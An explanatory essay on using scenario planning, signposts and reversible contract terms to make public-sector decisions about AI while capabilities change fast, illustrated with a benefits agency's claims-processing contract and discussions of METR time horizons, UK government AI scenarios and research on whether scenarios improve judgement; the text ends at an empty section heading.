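# Scenario planning and staged, reversible commitments when AI capability changes fast

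## Why plans built on fixed assumptions about AI fail

Scenario planning is a way of making decisions when nobody knows what will happen. Planners write several coherent descriptions of what might happen and check how a proposed decision would turn out in each. An organisation can then act through staged or reversible commitments. It commits in steps, or on terms that let it back out at a known cost, so it can change course as it learns. Armies, oil companies and drug regulators used methods like these long before modern AI. They are relevant to AI because governments and firms must now sign contracts and pass laws that run for years, while AI capabilities change within months.

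At the end of 2026, a public agency that pays disability and housing benefits might receive an offer for a five-year AI claims-processing contract. The software would read applications, check them against records and draft decisions for a fixed price per claim. To judge the offer, the agency has to guess what AI will be able to do in 2030, the contract's fourth year. By then, AI systems may decide routine claims more reliably than a caseworker, at a tenth of the price, and the agency would be locked into an obsolete product. Or progress may stall and a person may still have to check every draft, in which case the agency would be short of the caseworkers whose posts it cut in year two to pay for the software.

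Whatever the agency decides will rest on planning assumptions, which are beliefs about the future that a plan depends on, such as "AI will not do this task within five years". Many of them are never written down. The fixed price per claim makes sense only if computing does not become much cheaper, and the staffing plan works only if fewer claims need a human each year. A plan can survive a wrong assumption if somebody notices in time and can still act. A five-year contract with no way out prevents the agency from acting, and usually nobody notices the mistake either, because nobody has a reason to look.

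An insurer that prices fire cover faces risk in the technical sense, because many thousands of houses have burned and it knows the probabilities well enough to set premiums that cover its losses. The agency has no such record. It faces deep uncertainty, which means that the people deciding cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) applies the idea to AI and describes three trajectories to 2030. If progress slows, AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks. If it continues, AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks. If it takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The office attached no likelihoods to these scenarios, so the agency cannot average across them without finding weights elsewhere, and the people it might ask disagree by decades about when AI will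 reach such capabilities.

The office also holds that collecting more data cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty, which seems too strong given its own history. It wrote its first AI scenarios for 2030 in 2023, published them in April 2025, and published replacements in June 2026. The team kept the main questions nearly unchanged but rewrote the whole evidence base. Three years of data had therefore resolved a good deal, though not where AI would be in 2030.

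### How quickly the assumptions have expired

The best-known measure of the pace comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its researchers introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. METR times human professionals on a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has each AI model attempt the same tasks several times and fits a curve to the results:

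p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon means the model has roughly even odds of completing tasks that take a person two hours, not that it works alone for two hours. The person is assumed to have little background in the task, and METR suggests picturing a new hire or a freelancer.

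| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | released February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| o3 | released April 2025 | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | released November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

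The figures down to Opus 4.5 come from a table that METR (2026) published in January, and they are slightly off. In March, METR corrected a penalty term that had made the fitted curves too shallow, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The Opus 4.6 figure comes from METR's (2026) post explaining the mistake and already includes the correction. The Mythos figure, which Anthropic, the model's developer, repeated in *When AI builds itself* (2026), is only a lower bound. When METR added Mythos to its running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

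These numbers are imprecise. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and METR says errors of a factor of two in either direction are common. But the estimates rose roughly two hundredfold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, in just under three years. An agency that signed a five-year contract in the month of GPT-4's release would still have had about two years left on it when Opus 4.6 came out.

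Plans that assume a steady rate of growth can also fail, because the rate has changed. METR's researchers reported in a March 2025 paper that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though they noted a possible acceleration from 2024. At the seven-month rate, horizons should have grown by a factor of about 2.4 over the next nine months. One of the paper's main authors estimates that they grew by a factor of about six, in a note written mostly to warn readers against reading too much into the metric (METR, 2026).

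In the January table, the estimated doubling time depends heavily on the starting year. It is 196.5 days when fitted to models since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023, and 88.6 days since 2024. Over the four years that matter to the benefits agency, those rates multiply the horizon by about 170, 2,300 and 92,000. None of these figures is reliable enough to put in a contract, since an exponential trend that has held for a few years may not continue. But a planner who extrapolates still has to choose a starting year, and that choice alone can change the forecast by a factor of more than 500. Equal multiples of the horizon also may not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data with a more flexible curve and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

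Meanwhile, METR's tests of AI capability were becoming too easy for the best models. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a human eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, with the best models able to do almost all of it. By November METR had built a harder suite, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

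Mathematics is a clearer example. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In June 2026 Epoch replaced the set with a corrected one of 43 problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from different versions of the test, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain it. An adviser would have been right to say in July 2025 that AI fails at nearly all mathematics of this difficulty, but a five-year contract signed then on that advice would still have had 46 months left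 in September 2026, when the advice was no longer true.

Assuming that AI will do everything by year four would also be a fixed assumption, and results from ordinary work give the agency reason to doubt it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch's office. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of Epoch's general capability index. According to internal figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. So in October the agents were still estimated to succeed slightly less than half the time, on tasks far shorter than the twelve hours that METR had measured for a model released in February.

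In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam uses data of this kind from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark, that real work is messier, and that the gap between benchmark results and workplace performance is growing. He is probably right that AI does worse at real work than the benchmarks suggest. It is less clear that planners can therefore rely on fixed assumptions, because a success rate that doubles in seven months will still invalidate a five-year assumption.

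The kind of task matters as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying *MIT Technology Review*, reports a similar split in METR's November results: gains continued on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A single benefits claim contains both kinds of work. Software can check whether an applicant's income falls below the limit, but deciding whether her back pain keeps her from working takes judgement. These two parts of the claim may become automatable years apart.

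### What the forecasters disagree about

If the agency cannot predict 2030 from recent measurements, it might turn to forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

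The forecast from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read *AI 2027* scenario, is about two decades earlier. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, now expects an intelligence explosion, a rapid loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi disagrees with the project's November update and puts the chance of an AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under one half, which implies that the project puts it at one half or more. Such a system would have to include what the project calls an automated coder, an AI that can take over all the programming at an AI company, so the project must expect that milestone at least as soon.

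Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the definitions. The institute's AGI must beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, while an automated coder needs to be good at only one occupation. A person could consistently expect the coder in 2027 and AGI much later if she thought that programming skill carries over slowly to law, nursing administration or benefits claims. The real disagreement is over Kokotajlo's view that automated research would bring most of the other skills soon afterwards. The agency needs to know when an AI system will decide claims well enough for its decisions to stand up on appeal, and neither date predicts that.

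Most of the latest evidence that should help narrow the gap is hidden. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) set off the November revisions. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks inside the company and concluded that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. Forecasters therefore moved their dates based on a conclusion they could not check, and Mother Jones quotes one sceptic as saying that the report "is missing too much". The same article notes that even most people who worry about AI takeover still think the extreme dangers are a few years away,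 not a few months.

According to thezvi, a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it stakes everything on 2027 and has no fallback if events come later. This holds whoever turns out to be right. The agency's five-year contract could fail for either reason.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting until things become clearer may not work, for a reason that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't yet understand its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time they do, the technology has become part of the economy and is slow and expensive to change. Collingridge wanted decision makers to prefer choices they could correct later, and he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

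The benefits agency would face this dilemma within a single contract. In year one, it can still choose another supplier, and its caseworkers still know how to decide a claim by hand, but it does not know which applicants the software will wrongly refuse. By year four, it can learn this from thousands of appeals. But it now has four years of records in the supplier's format and far fewer caseworkers, so it can hardly afford to fix the problems it has found.

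*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) discusses a closely related problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence dilemma. Governments that act too early may entrench weak or badly aimed measures, but if they wait for fuller evidence, they may leave people exposed to harm in the meantime. Xavier proposes that public bodies not rely on a single forecast and that they design rules that stay usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. The article draws together other people's reports and does not test the proposal on any institution.

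AI may make Collingridge's dilemma worse in one respect. He assumed that understanding comes with time, but by the time an agency understands an AI system, that system may be two generations old, and the tests the agency would use to assess the newest one may have saturated.

People in this position have several tools. With scenarios, the agency can test the contract against different versions of 2030 before signing it, and an adaptive plan records in advance what the agency would change in each. A signpost is an observable sign that a particular future is arriving or that a planning assumption is failing, and a trigger is a preset value of that signpost at which somebody must take a named action. On a review date, chosen in advance, the agency must re-examine its decision. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Option value is the extra worth of a choice that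 leaves room to act on later knowledge, and planners can use it to compare the benefits of flexibility with its drawbacks. In a staged rollout, a developer or buyer expands the use of a system in stages, and the system must pass a test, called a gate, before each new one. The developer also needs a workable way to withdraw the model if a fault appears after release. A buyer can protect itself with a reversible commitment, which it can undo later at a known and tolerable exit cost. A company or government unwilling to restrict itself today can make a conditional commitment, a promise to take a stated action if a stated capability or event appears.

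Keeping options open has drawbacks. Suppliers charge more for a contract that the customer can leave after a year. Caseworkers have little reason to retrain for a system that may be dropped within months. If a legislature waits for evidence, the industry may grow large enough to block the law. So it is sometimes better to commit early, on a guess, and accept the risk of being wrong.

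## How scenarios are built, and whether they improve decisions

Scenario writing began in the 1950s with problems that had no precedent. Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, used scenarios to think about how a nuclear war might start and unfold. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a war, so he could not extrapolate from earlier cases. He wrote out sequences of events in enough detail for planners to see where their assumptions failed.

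Pierre Wack developed scenario planning for business at Royal Dutch Shell, which started using it in the late 1960s. His first scenarios mostly restated uncertainties that Shell's managers already knew about, and they did little with them. He then began to separate what was truly uncertain from developments already under way, and showed the managers why oil-producing countries would soon have reasons to hold back supply. Shell responded well to the price shock of 1973, and other companies took notice. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest US companies, reported using scenarios, according to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014).

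### The two-by-two grid

A standard way to build scenarios is to cross two uncertainties. Planners list the forces that could affect their decision, then pick two critical uncertainties, which are factors both highly important to the outcome and highly uncertain. They define two extremes for each and write a story for each of the four combinations. Factors that are important but predictable go into every scenario as background. For example, an ageing population may matter a great deal to a benefits agency, but demographers can predict it fairly well.

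The agency with the five-year contract might build its scenarios around how well AI judges medical evidence in 2030 and whether the courts let software refuse a claim without a human decision.

| | Courts let software refuse claims | Courts require a human decision |
|---|---|---|
| **AI judges medical evidence well** | Newer systems do the whole job for less, and the agency is stuck with the old price | The drafts are good, but caseworkers must still review and sign them |
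| **AI judges it poorly** | Wrongful refusals pile up and appeals follow | Caseworkers redo most of the drafts, and there are too few caseworkers |

The agency needs caseworkers in both futures in the right-hand column, however good the software becomes. It can therefore tell without a forecast that cutting their posts in year two would be a mistake in either one.

The method's weak point is the choice of axes. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other safety-critical industries, notes that scenario analysis gives no guidance on how to choose and combine the driving forces, so the result depends heavily on who takes part. If the agency's planners had picked the price of computing and the supplier's solvency, they would have written four quite different scenarios and might never have considered the courts.

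### Morphological analysis

Two axes are few for a subject like AI. Morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky devised, can handle more. Planners list all the factors that matter and a handful of possible values for each, and then reject the combinations that contradict themselves. To do this they check the values in pairs. With n factors and k values for each:

number of combinations = kⁿ

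number of pairs to check = k² × n(n − 1)/2

Five factors with two values each give 32 combinations and 40 pairs of values, so checking pairs saves no work. But six factors with five values each give 15,625 combinations and only 375 pairs, which a panel could check in a few days. Rejecting one pair also removes every combination that contains it, which is 8 of the 32 in the smaller example.

*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) applies the check in a study of what traces a future civilisation might leave for distant astronomers to detect. The researchers scored each pair of values from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency) and kept only pairs that scored 2 or 3. They had Claude, Anthropic's language model, supply arguments about the pairs, but people made the final assessment.

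Checking factors in pairs can miss a contradiction that appears only when three are combined. The check also depends on what the panel can imagine. A future that would surprise everyone may look inconsistent beforehand, so the panel could discard the scenario planners most need.

### How the UK government built its AI scenarios

In 2023, the UK Government Office for Science combined this technique with expert workshops, drawing on more than 70 experts. It began with five critical uncertainties: how capable AI would become, who would own and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and whether countries would cooperate. For each, it defined two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 (2⁵) combinations.

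The team tested each outcome against every other and eliminated the 19 combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a full narrative for each. The other eight had also passed the plausibility test, so their omission does not show that they were unlikely.

The 2026 revision of GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) has six critical uncertainties, because reviewers thought the first set had mixed up how widely people use AI with how it affects jobs. Each uncertainty now has a defined scale from 1 to 5. In two of the five new scenarios, AI progress slows; in two it continues, and in one it takes off. The table compares each new scenario's scores with those of its closest 2025 predecessor, with an arrow from the old score to the new one.

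| 2026 scenario (2023 predecessor) | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn (AI Disappoints) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 1 | 3 → 3 |
| Open Frontier (AI "Wild West") | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 3 | 2 → 2 |
| Augmented Growth (new) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy (AI Disrupts the Workforce) | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 4 | 1 → 1 |
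| Take-Off (Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge) | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 5 | 2 → 1 |

The scores are less reliable than they look. For instance, the Government Office for Science scores access in Slow Burn at 2 in the annex on changes but at 3 in the narrative.

### How the first set aged

GO-Science wrote the first scenarios quickly for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and warned that parts of them might soon be out of date. The report's cover is dated January 2024, but it was published in April 2025, when its evidence was about 18 months old. Its timeline of AI progress ended in 2023, with models such as GPT-4. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon about 35 times as long as GPT-4's. The scenarios remained the government's current set for 14 months after publication.

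The slow-progress scenario is the most clearly outdated. In AI Disappoints, capabilities improve "somewhat" after the early 2020s and investors look for the next big thing. In its 2026 replacement, Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. Both score 1 for capability because the scale is relative. The Government Office for Science explains that even a 1 now means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. A department that used AI Disappoints as its cautious case in 2025 tested its plans against a future the office considered too pessimistic about AI a year later.

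The office also made some changes for reasons other than new evidence. It lowered the security score of its most extreme scenario from 4 to 1, partly because the old score had never matched the story. It had deliberately left out benign futures the first time, so it added Augmented Growth, a scenario in which AI is fairly safe and most people keep their jobs, to give a more balanced picture.

One of the changes may have made the set less useful. The first set included Unpredictable Advanced AI, with a capability score of 5 and a use score of 2. The office merged it into Take-Off, where adoption is 4. No 2026 scenario combines highly capable AI with low adoption, although the office says this could happen if legal or organisational barriers remain. That combination is one of the four futures in the benefits agency's grid, and perhaps the most likely. An agency that relied on the official set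 would have to write that scenario itself.

The new set is also becoming outdated. Its introduction cites METR figures that imply time horizons have doubled roughly every three months since March 2024, but its annex still gives METR's older estimate of about seven months.

### Should scenarios come with probabilities?

The office has a good reason to leave out likelihoods, because the scenarios it built are not mutually exclusive. The real future may mix elements of several or pass from one into another, so it is hard to say what a 20% chance of Slow Burn would mean. If it means that every detail of the story comes true, the chance is practically zero. The three capability trajectories would be easier to put numbers on, because they describe coarser outcomes and overlap less.

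But leaving out probabilities does not stop people from assigning them implicitly. When the UK's health department adapted the scenarios, it assumed high AI capability as a baseline and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that the strategic question was how the UK would deploy advanced AI and get value from it, not whether such AI would exist. That is defensible for some questions, but in effect it gives slow progress a probability of zero. If the benefits agency made the same choice, it would never test its plans against a future in which it runs short of caseworkers because the software stopped improving.

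The appliedAI Institute in Germany states probabilities for its AI scenarios, so a reader who disagrees can substitute her own and see whether the decision changes. But one outcome is weak evidence of whether the probabilities were accurate. If a scenario given a 20% probability happens, the estimate may still have been right.

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, instead tells a single story, almost month by month, about a fictional AI company whose systems come to automate its own research. The story splits into two endings only near the close. It includes checkable numerical predictions, such as that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025. The best models were scoring about 75% that August.

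When the authors graded their 2025 predictions in early 2026, they estimated that progress on the measurable items had run at very roughly 65% of the story's pace. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. In the story, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take about 35 months, putting it in early 2028. The real date could easily be earlier or later, since the story depends on progress speeding up as AI takes over the research. Readers can make this correction to the story, but not to Slow Burn, because the story gives specific numbers and dates.

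Readers can easily mistake a single storyline for a forecast of the most likely future. *AI 2027* was not quite that even for its lead author, whose median date was a year later than the scenario's when it was published. The scenario's strength is in showing how one event could lead to the next. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly argues that narrative methods may help people reason about breaks from trend that quantitative models struggle to capture. It cites science fiction writers who described cyberspace and ubiquitous social media before they existed, but this is weak evidence because writers have also described many things that never happened.

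### What the experiments found

Companies that use scenarios tend to tell success stories about them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* includes one about the parcel company UPS, whose managers decided to invest in retail locations because of a scenario, but adds that evidence of any effect on executives' judgement is "almost nonexistent". A 2001 field study did find that firms using scenarios grew faster and made more profit, though Phadnis and colleagues point out that stronger firms may be more likely to take up scenario planning.

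Early experiments tested whether scenarios reduce overconfidence, with conflicting results. Schoemaker reported four experiments in *Multiple scenario development* (1993), two of them on confidence. In those two, business students forecast quantities such as a firm's market share, with a range around each estimate. They gave wider ranges after working with scenarios, which is an improvement only if their earlier ranges were too narrow. He had no control group. Three years later, Kuhn and Sniezek used one and found the opposite effect. Their psychology students became more confident in forecasts of quantities such as Chicago's murder rate 50 years ahead after reading one or more scenarios. The business students knew their subject better, which may explain the difference.

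Phadnis and colleagues tested people who make such decisions for a living. They ran one-day workshops for three US transport agencies, where company executives, government planners and other specialists assessed real investments in ports, roads and railways over a 30-year horizon. The experts gave recommendations before seeing any scenario. Each then read one scenario and discussed it in a group. In the afternoon they all met to compare how the investments performed in each scenario. In the first two workshops, the experts gave recommendations again after discussing their own scenario and once more after seeing all the scenarios.

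More than half of the experts' judgements changed after they had seen all the scenarios, but their overall confidence did not. In the second workshop, for example, 198 of 285 judgements changed. Average confidence was 81.1% before and 81.4% after.

The third workshop bears most directly on staged and reversible commitments. For each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, 27 experts chose among four investment strategies, ranging from building specific projects (the least flexible) to setting money aside and deciding later (the most flexible). They chose the least flexible strategy 65% of the time before the workshop and 50% afterwards. The share choosing the second most flexible strategy rose from 12% to 23%.

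This is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks. The workshop had no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The experts learned from the questionnaire which strategies were more flexible, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers hoped for. The statistical test also treated 351 answers from only 27 people as independent. After the exercise, the least flexible option was still the most popular.

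The same research found that experts who worked with a single scenario tended to move towards the investments that suited it. In the second workshop, experts changed 62 judgements about investments that were useful in their scenario, and 39 of these became more favourable. They also changed 70 judgements about investments that were wasteful in their scenario, and 48 of these became less favourable. The effect may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the experts whose views changed also voted on which investments counted as useful. Experts changed 37% of the judgements they had called certain, compared with 71% of all judgements. An official who reads only *AI 2027* should expect her judgement to shift in a similar way, though less on questions where she is already certain.

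*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) provides a better comparison. Participants recommended a strategy for managing an imaginary fishery, using a decision tool that presented the uncertainty either as scenarios or as a forecast. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but the scenario group significantly more often chose robust strategies, which perform well across the full range of uncertainties. This was apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases. The benefits agency needs something close to this, but unlike the participants, it must justify the cost of caution to a finance ministry.

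Other studies, mostly in the laboratory, also find benefits. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are worded differently. Scenarios also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, players of a business simulation had to abandon a strategy that no longer worked. Analysing several scenarios helped them switch, though how much it helped depended on their earlier performance.

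*The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016) studied four companies and found that participants shifted towards more intuitive ways of deciding. This result is harder to interpret, because whether the shift helps depends on how good their intuitions are, and most people's intuitions about AI come from systems that are already obsolete.

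### Tetlock's objection

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring political experts' predictions, tested scenario exercises as a cure for overconfidence and found that imagining a future makes it seem more likely. The people who sell such exercises urge clients "to imagine a wider range of futures than they normally would", he wrote in a passage quoted by Econlib (2006). When his experts did this, they raised their probabilities for one scenario after another until the total was well over 100%.

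If a set of outcomes covers every possibility and no two can happen together, their probabilities must add up to one. Suppose an official at a benefits agency thinks there is a 30% chance that software will decide most claims by 2030. A workshop then presents three ways it could happen: a technical breakthrough, a change in the law, and a budget crisis that forces the agency to automate. She gives them probabilities of 20%, 15% and 15%. If the stories do not overlap, she has raised her estimate to 50% without learning anything new about the world.

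According to LeCompte's review of Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the effect was stronger for experts than for amateurs, and stronger for stories of change than for stories in which things stay as they are. More detail made it worse. It was worst among the open-minded, self-critical thinkers whom Tetlock called foxes, who were otherwise his best forecasters. The rigid thinkers he called hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates once he pointed out the error. Limited evidence suggested that the exercises made forecasts less accurate, especially those of the foxes.

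Tetlock and Schoemaker disagree less about the psychology of scenarios than about whether to exploit it. Adding detail to a story cannot make it more probable, because two things cannot be more likely to happen together than either is alone. People often judge the more detailed story to be more probable anyway, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Schoemaker thought that scenarios used this error to counter overconfidence, because a vivid story makes a neglected future feel possible. That may be worthwhile for a manager who has considered only one future, but it is less useful and riskier for someone who already takes many futures seriously, as foxes do.

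Defenders of scenario planning can reply that Tetlock tested the wrong thing, because scenarios are for testing plans. The Government Office for Science says its own scenarios are not predictions. An engineer can learn that a bridge would collapse in a flood without estimating how likely the flood is. Similarly, the agency learned from its grid that cutting caseworkers would be a mistake in two of the four futures, and this holds even if it misjudged their probabilities. Gong and colleagues' result supports the reply, since their participants made more robust choices with scenarios than with a forecast.

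The reply works as long as protection is cheap. Otherwise, somebody has to decide whether the danger is likely enough to justify the cost. Suppose the supplier charges 2 million for the right to leave the contract after two years, and leaving would save the agency 20 million if the software became obsolete. If that is the only benefit, the right is worth buying when the chance of obsolescence is above 2/20, or 10%. Officials who would have put the chance at 5% before a workshop, and put it at 15% afterwards, will buy protection they would earlier have refused. They may be right to change their minds if the workshop showed them something they had missed, but they should be able to say what it was.

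Scaling the probabilities back until they add up to 100% does not fully correct the distortion. When Tetlock's foxes corrected their totals, they kept the relative weights from the exercise, so the most vivid stories still counted for too much. It is safer to write down the probabilities before anyone reads a scenario, as Phadnis and colleagues did with their experts' recommendations, and to ask for a reason whenever a probability changes.

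## Turning scenarios into a plan that can change

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises to help an agency that has its scenarios decide which agreements to sign. Its own scenarios leave out any action by the UK government, so officials can add a policy to each one and ask what difference it would make.

Backcasting starts from a future the planners want. They describe it, then work backwards to today, listing what has to happen along the way and separating what they control from what they can only influence. Suppose the benefits agency wants software to settle simple claims within a day by 2030, leaving caseworkers free for the hard ones. The agency will probably change supplier at least once before then, so it needs records that any supplier can read, and any contract it signs now needs a clause about formats. It might have missed that clause if it had started planning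 from the supplier's offer.

Stress-testing starts from an existing plan. Planners run the plan through every scenario and ask where it fails, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to start, stop or change today to keep it working. They give priority to changes that help in more than one scenario, as keeping the caseworkers did in the agency's two-by-two grid.

Shock-testing adds a surprise to a scenario. A policy everyone expected to work may fail, a trend may stop, or an unforeseen event may occur. For example, the agency may find that the caseworkers it relies on to catch the software's errors approve nearly every draft unread. Computing may become more expensive, or the supplier may go bankrupt in year three.

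These exercises are cheap and can expose serious weaknesses. But they don't help the agency weigh a loss in one future against a gain in another, or decide the order in which to make changes. More formal methods exist for both.

### Assumption-based planning

In the 1980s, the US Army planned its doctrine up to 30 years ahead by projecting trends. Researchers at RAND thought this would fail in very uncertain times, and the end of the Cold War soon made even the near future hard to project. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, proposed starting from the plan itself and asking what would have to be true for it to work. The method has five steps:

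1. Planners list the assumptions behind the plan, including those nobody wrote down, and pick out the important ones. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it. The benefits agency's staffing plan assumes that fewer claims will need a caseworker each year.
2. They ask which of these assumptions could plausibly fail before the plan ends. This one would fail if the software stopped improving at medical evidence.
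3. They choose signposts that would show an assumption weakening. The agency could track the share of drafts that caseworkers have to rewrite.
4. They look for shaping actions, which usually make an assumption more likely to hold. The agency could require its supplier to correct the software whenever an appeal exposes an error.
5. They look for hedging actions, which prepare for the assumption's failure. The agency could keep a unit of caseworkers who decide claims without the software.

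Planners find hedging actions by supposing that an assumption has already failed and planning again from there. This lets them put off arguing about how likely the failure is, at least until they have to decide whether to pay for the hedge.

In a later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls the important assumptions "load-bearing". He recommends showing the list to outsiders, who often notice assumptions that seemed too obvious to write down. He also warns that a plan can create new assumptions. If the agency cuts caseworkers to pay for software, it is assuming that it could hire them back.

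The evidence that the method works is mostly anecdotal. In one of Dewar's examples, a manufacturer's plans in late 2000 assumed continued economic growth. The head of planning agreed that the company should think about a downturn, but the market turned before it did. In another, from 1987, the method revealed that proposed military doctrine relied on the United States keeping its lead in long-range weapons, and the planners changed the doctrine to address this. The first example shows that the method can find a dangerous assumption, but not that finding it helped much. Dewar and colleagues had conceded in 1993 that following a single plan over time proves little without a rival plan to compare it with. They preferred the weaker test of whether planners found the method useful.

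### Robust decision making

In a conventional analysis, people first agree on how likely each future is and then calculate which option is best. If they can't agree on the probabilities, they get stuck, and anyone who dislikes the recommended option can attack the forecast instead. In robust decision making, analysts start with the options and look for one that performs well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of futures. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the method's purpose as improving decisions rather than predictions.

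The analysts first agree with the decision makers on goals, options and uncertain factors, then build a computer model that connects them. They run each option through hundreds or thousands of combinations of the uncertain factors. An algorithm then searches the results for the conditions that best separate the runs where an option fails from those where it succeeds. The analysts show the decision makers these conditions, redesign the option to cope with them, and run the model again.

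Robalino and Lempert used an early form of the method in 2000 to study whether governments should subsidise low-carbon technology as well as tax carbon. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, such as how quickly news about a technology spreads among firms. They kept 1,611 combinations of these inputs that were consistent with economic history since 1950 but produced emissions in the middle of this century that differed by up to a factor of ten. In each of these futures, they compared taxes, subsidies, both and neither. Using both was the most robust choice, and people could accept this without agreeing on which of the 1,611 futures was likely.

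The method partly solves a problem with the two-by-two grid, which requires planners to choose the axes before they know what would make the plan fail. The benefits agency might vary the software's error rate, rival suppliers' prices, wages and court rulings in a model, and find that its contract loses money whenever rival prices halve by year three, almost regardless of how the courts rule. That price drop would then be a scenario worth discussing. But the model can only test the factors its builders include.

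### Adaptive pathways

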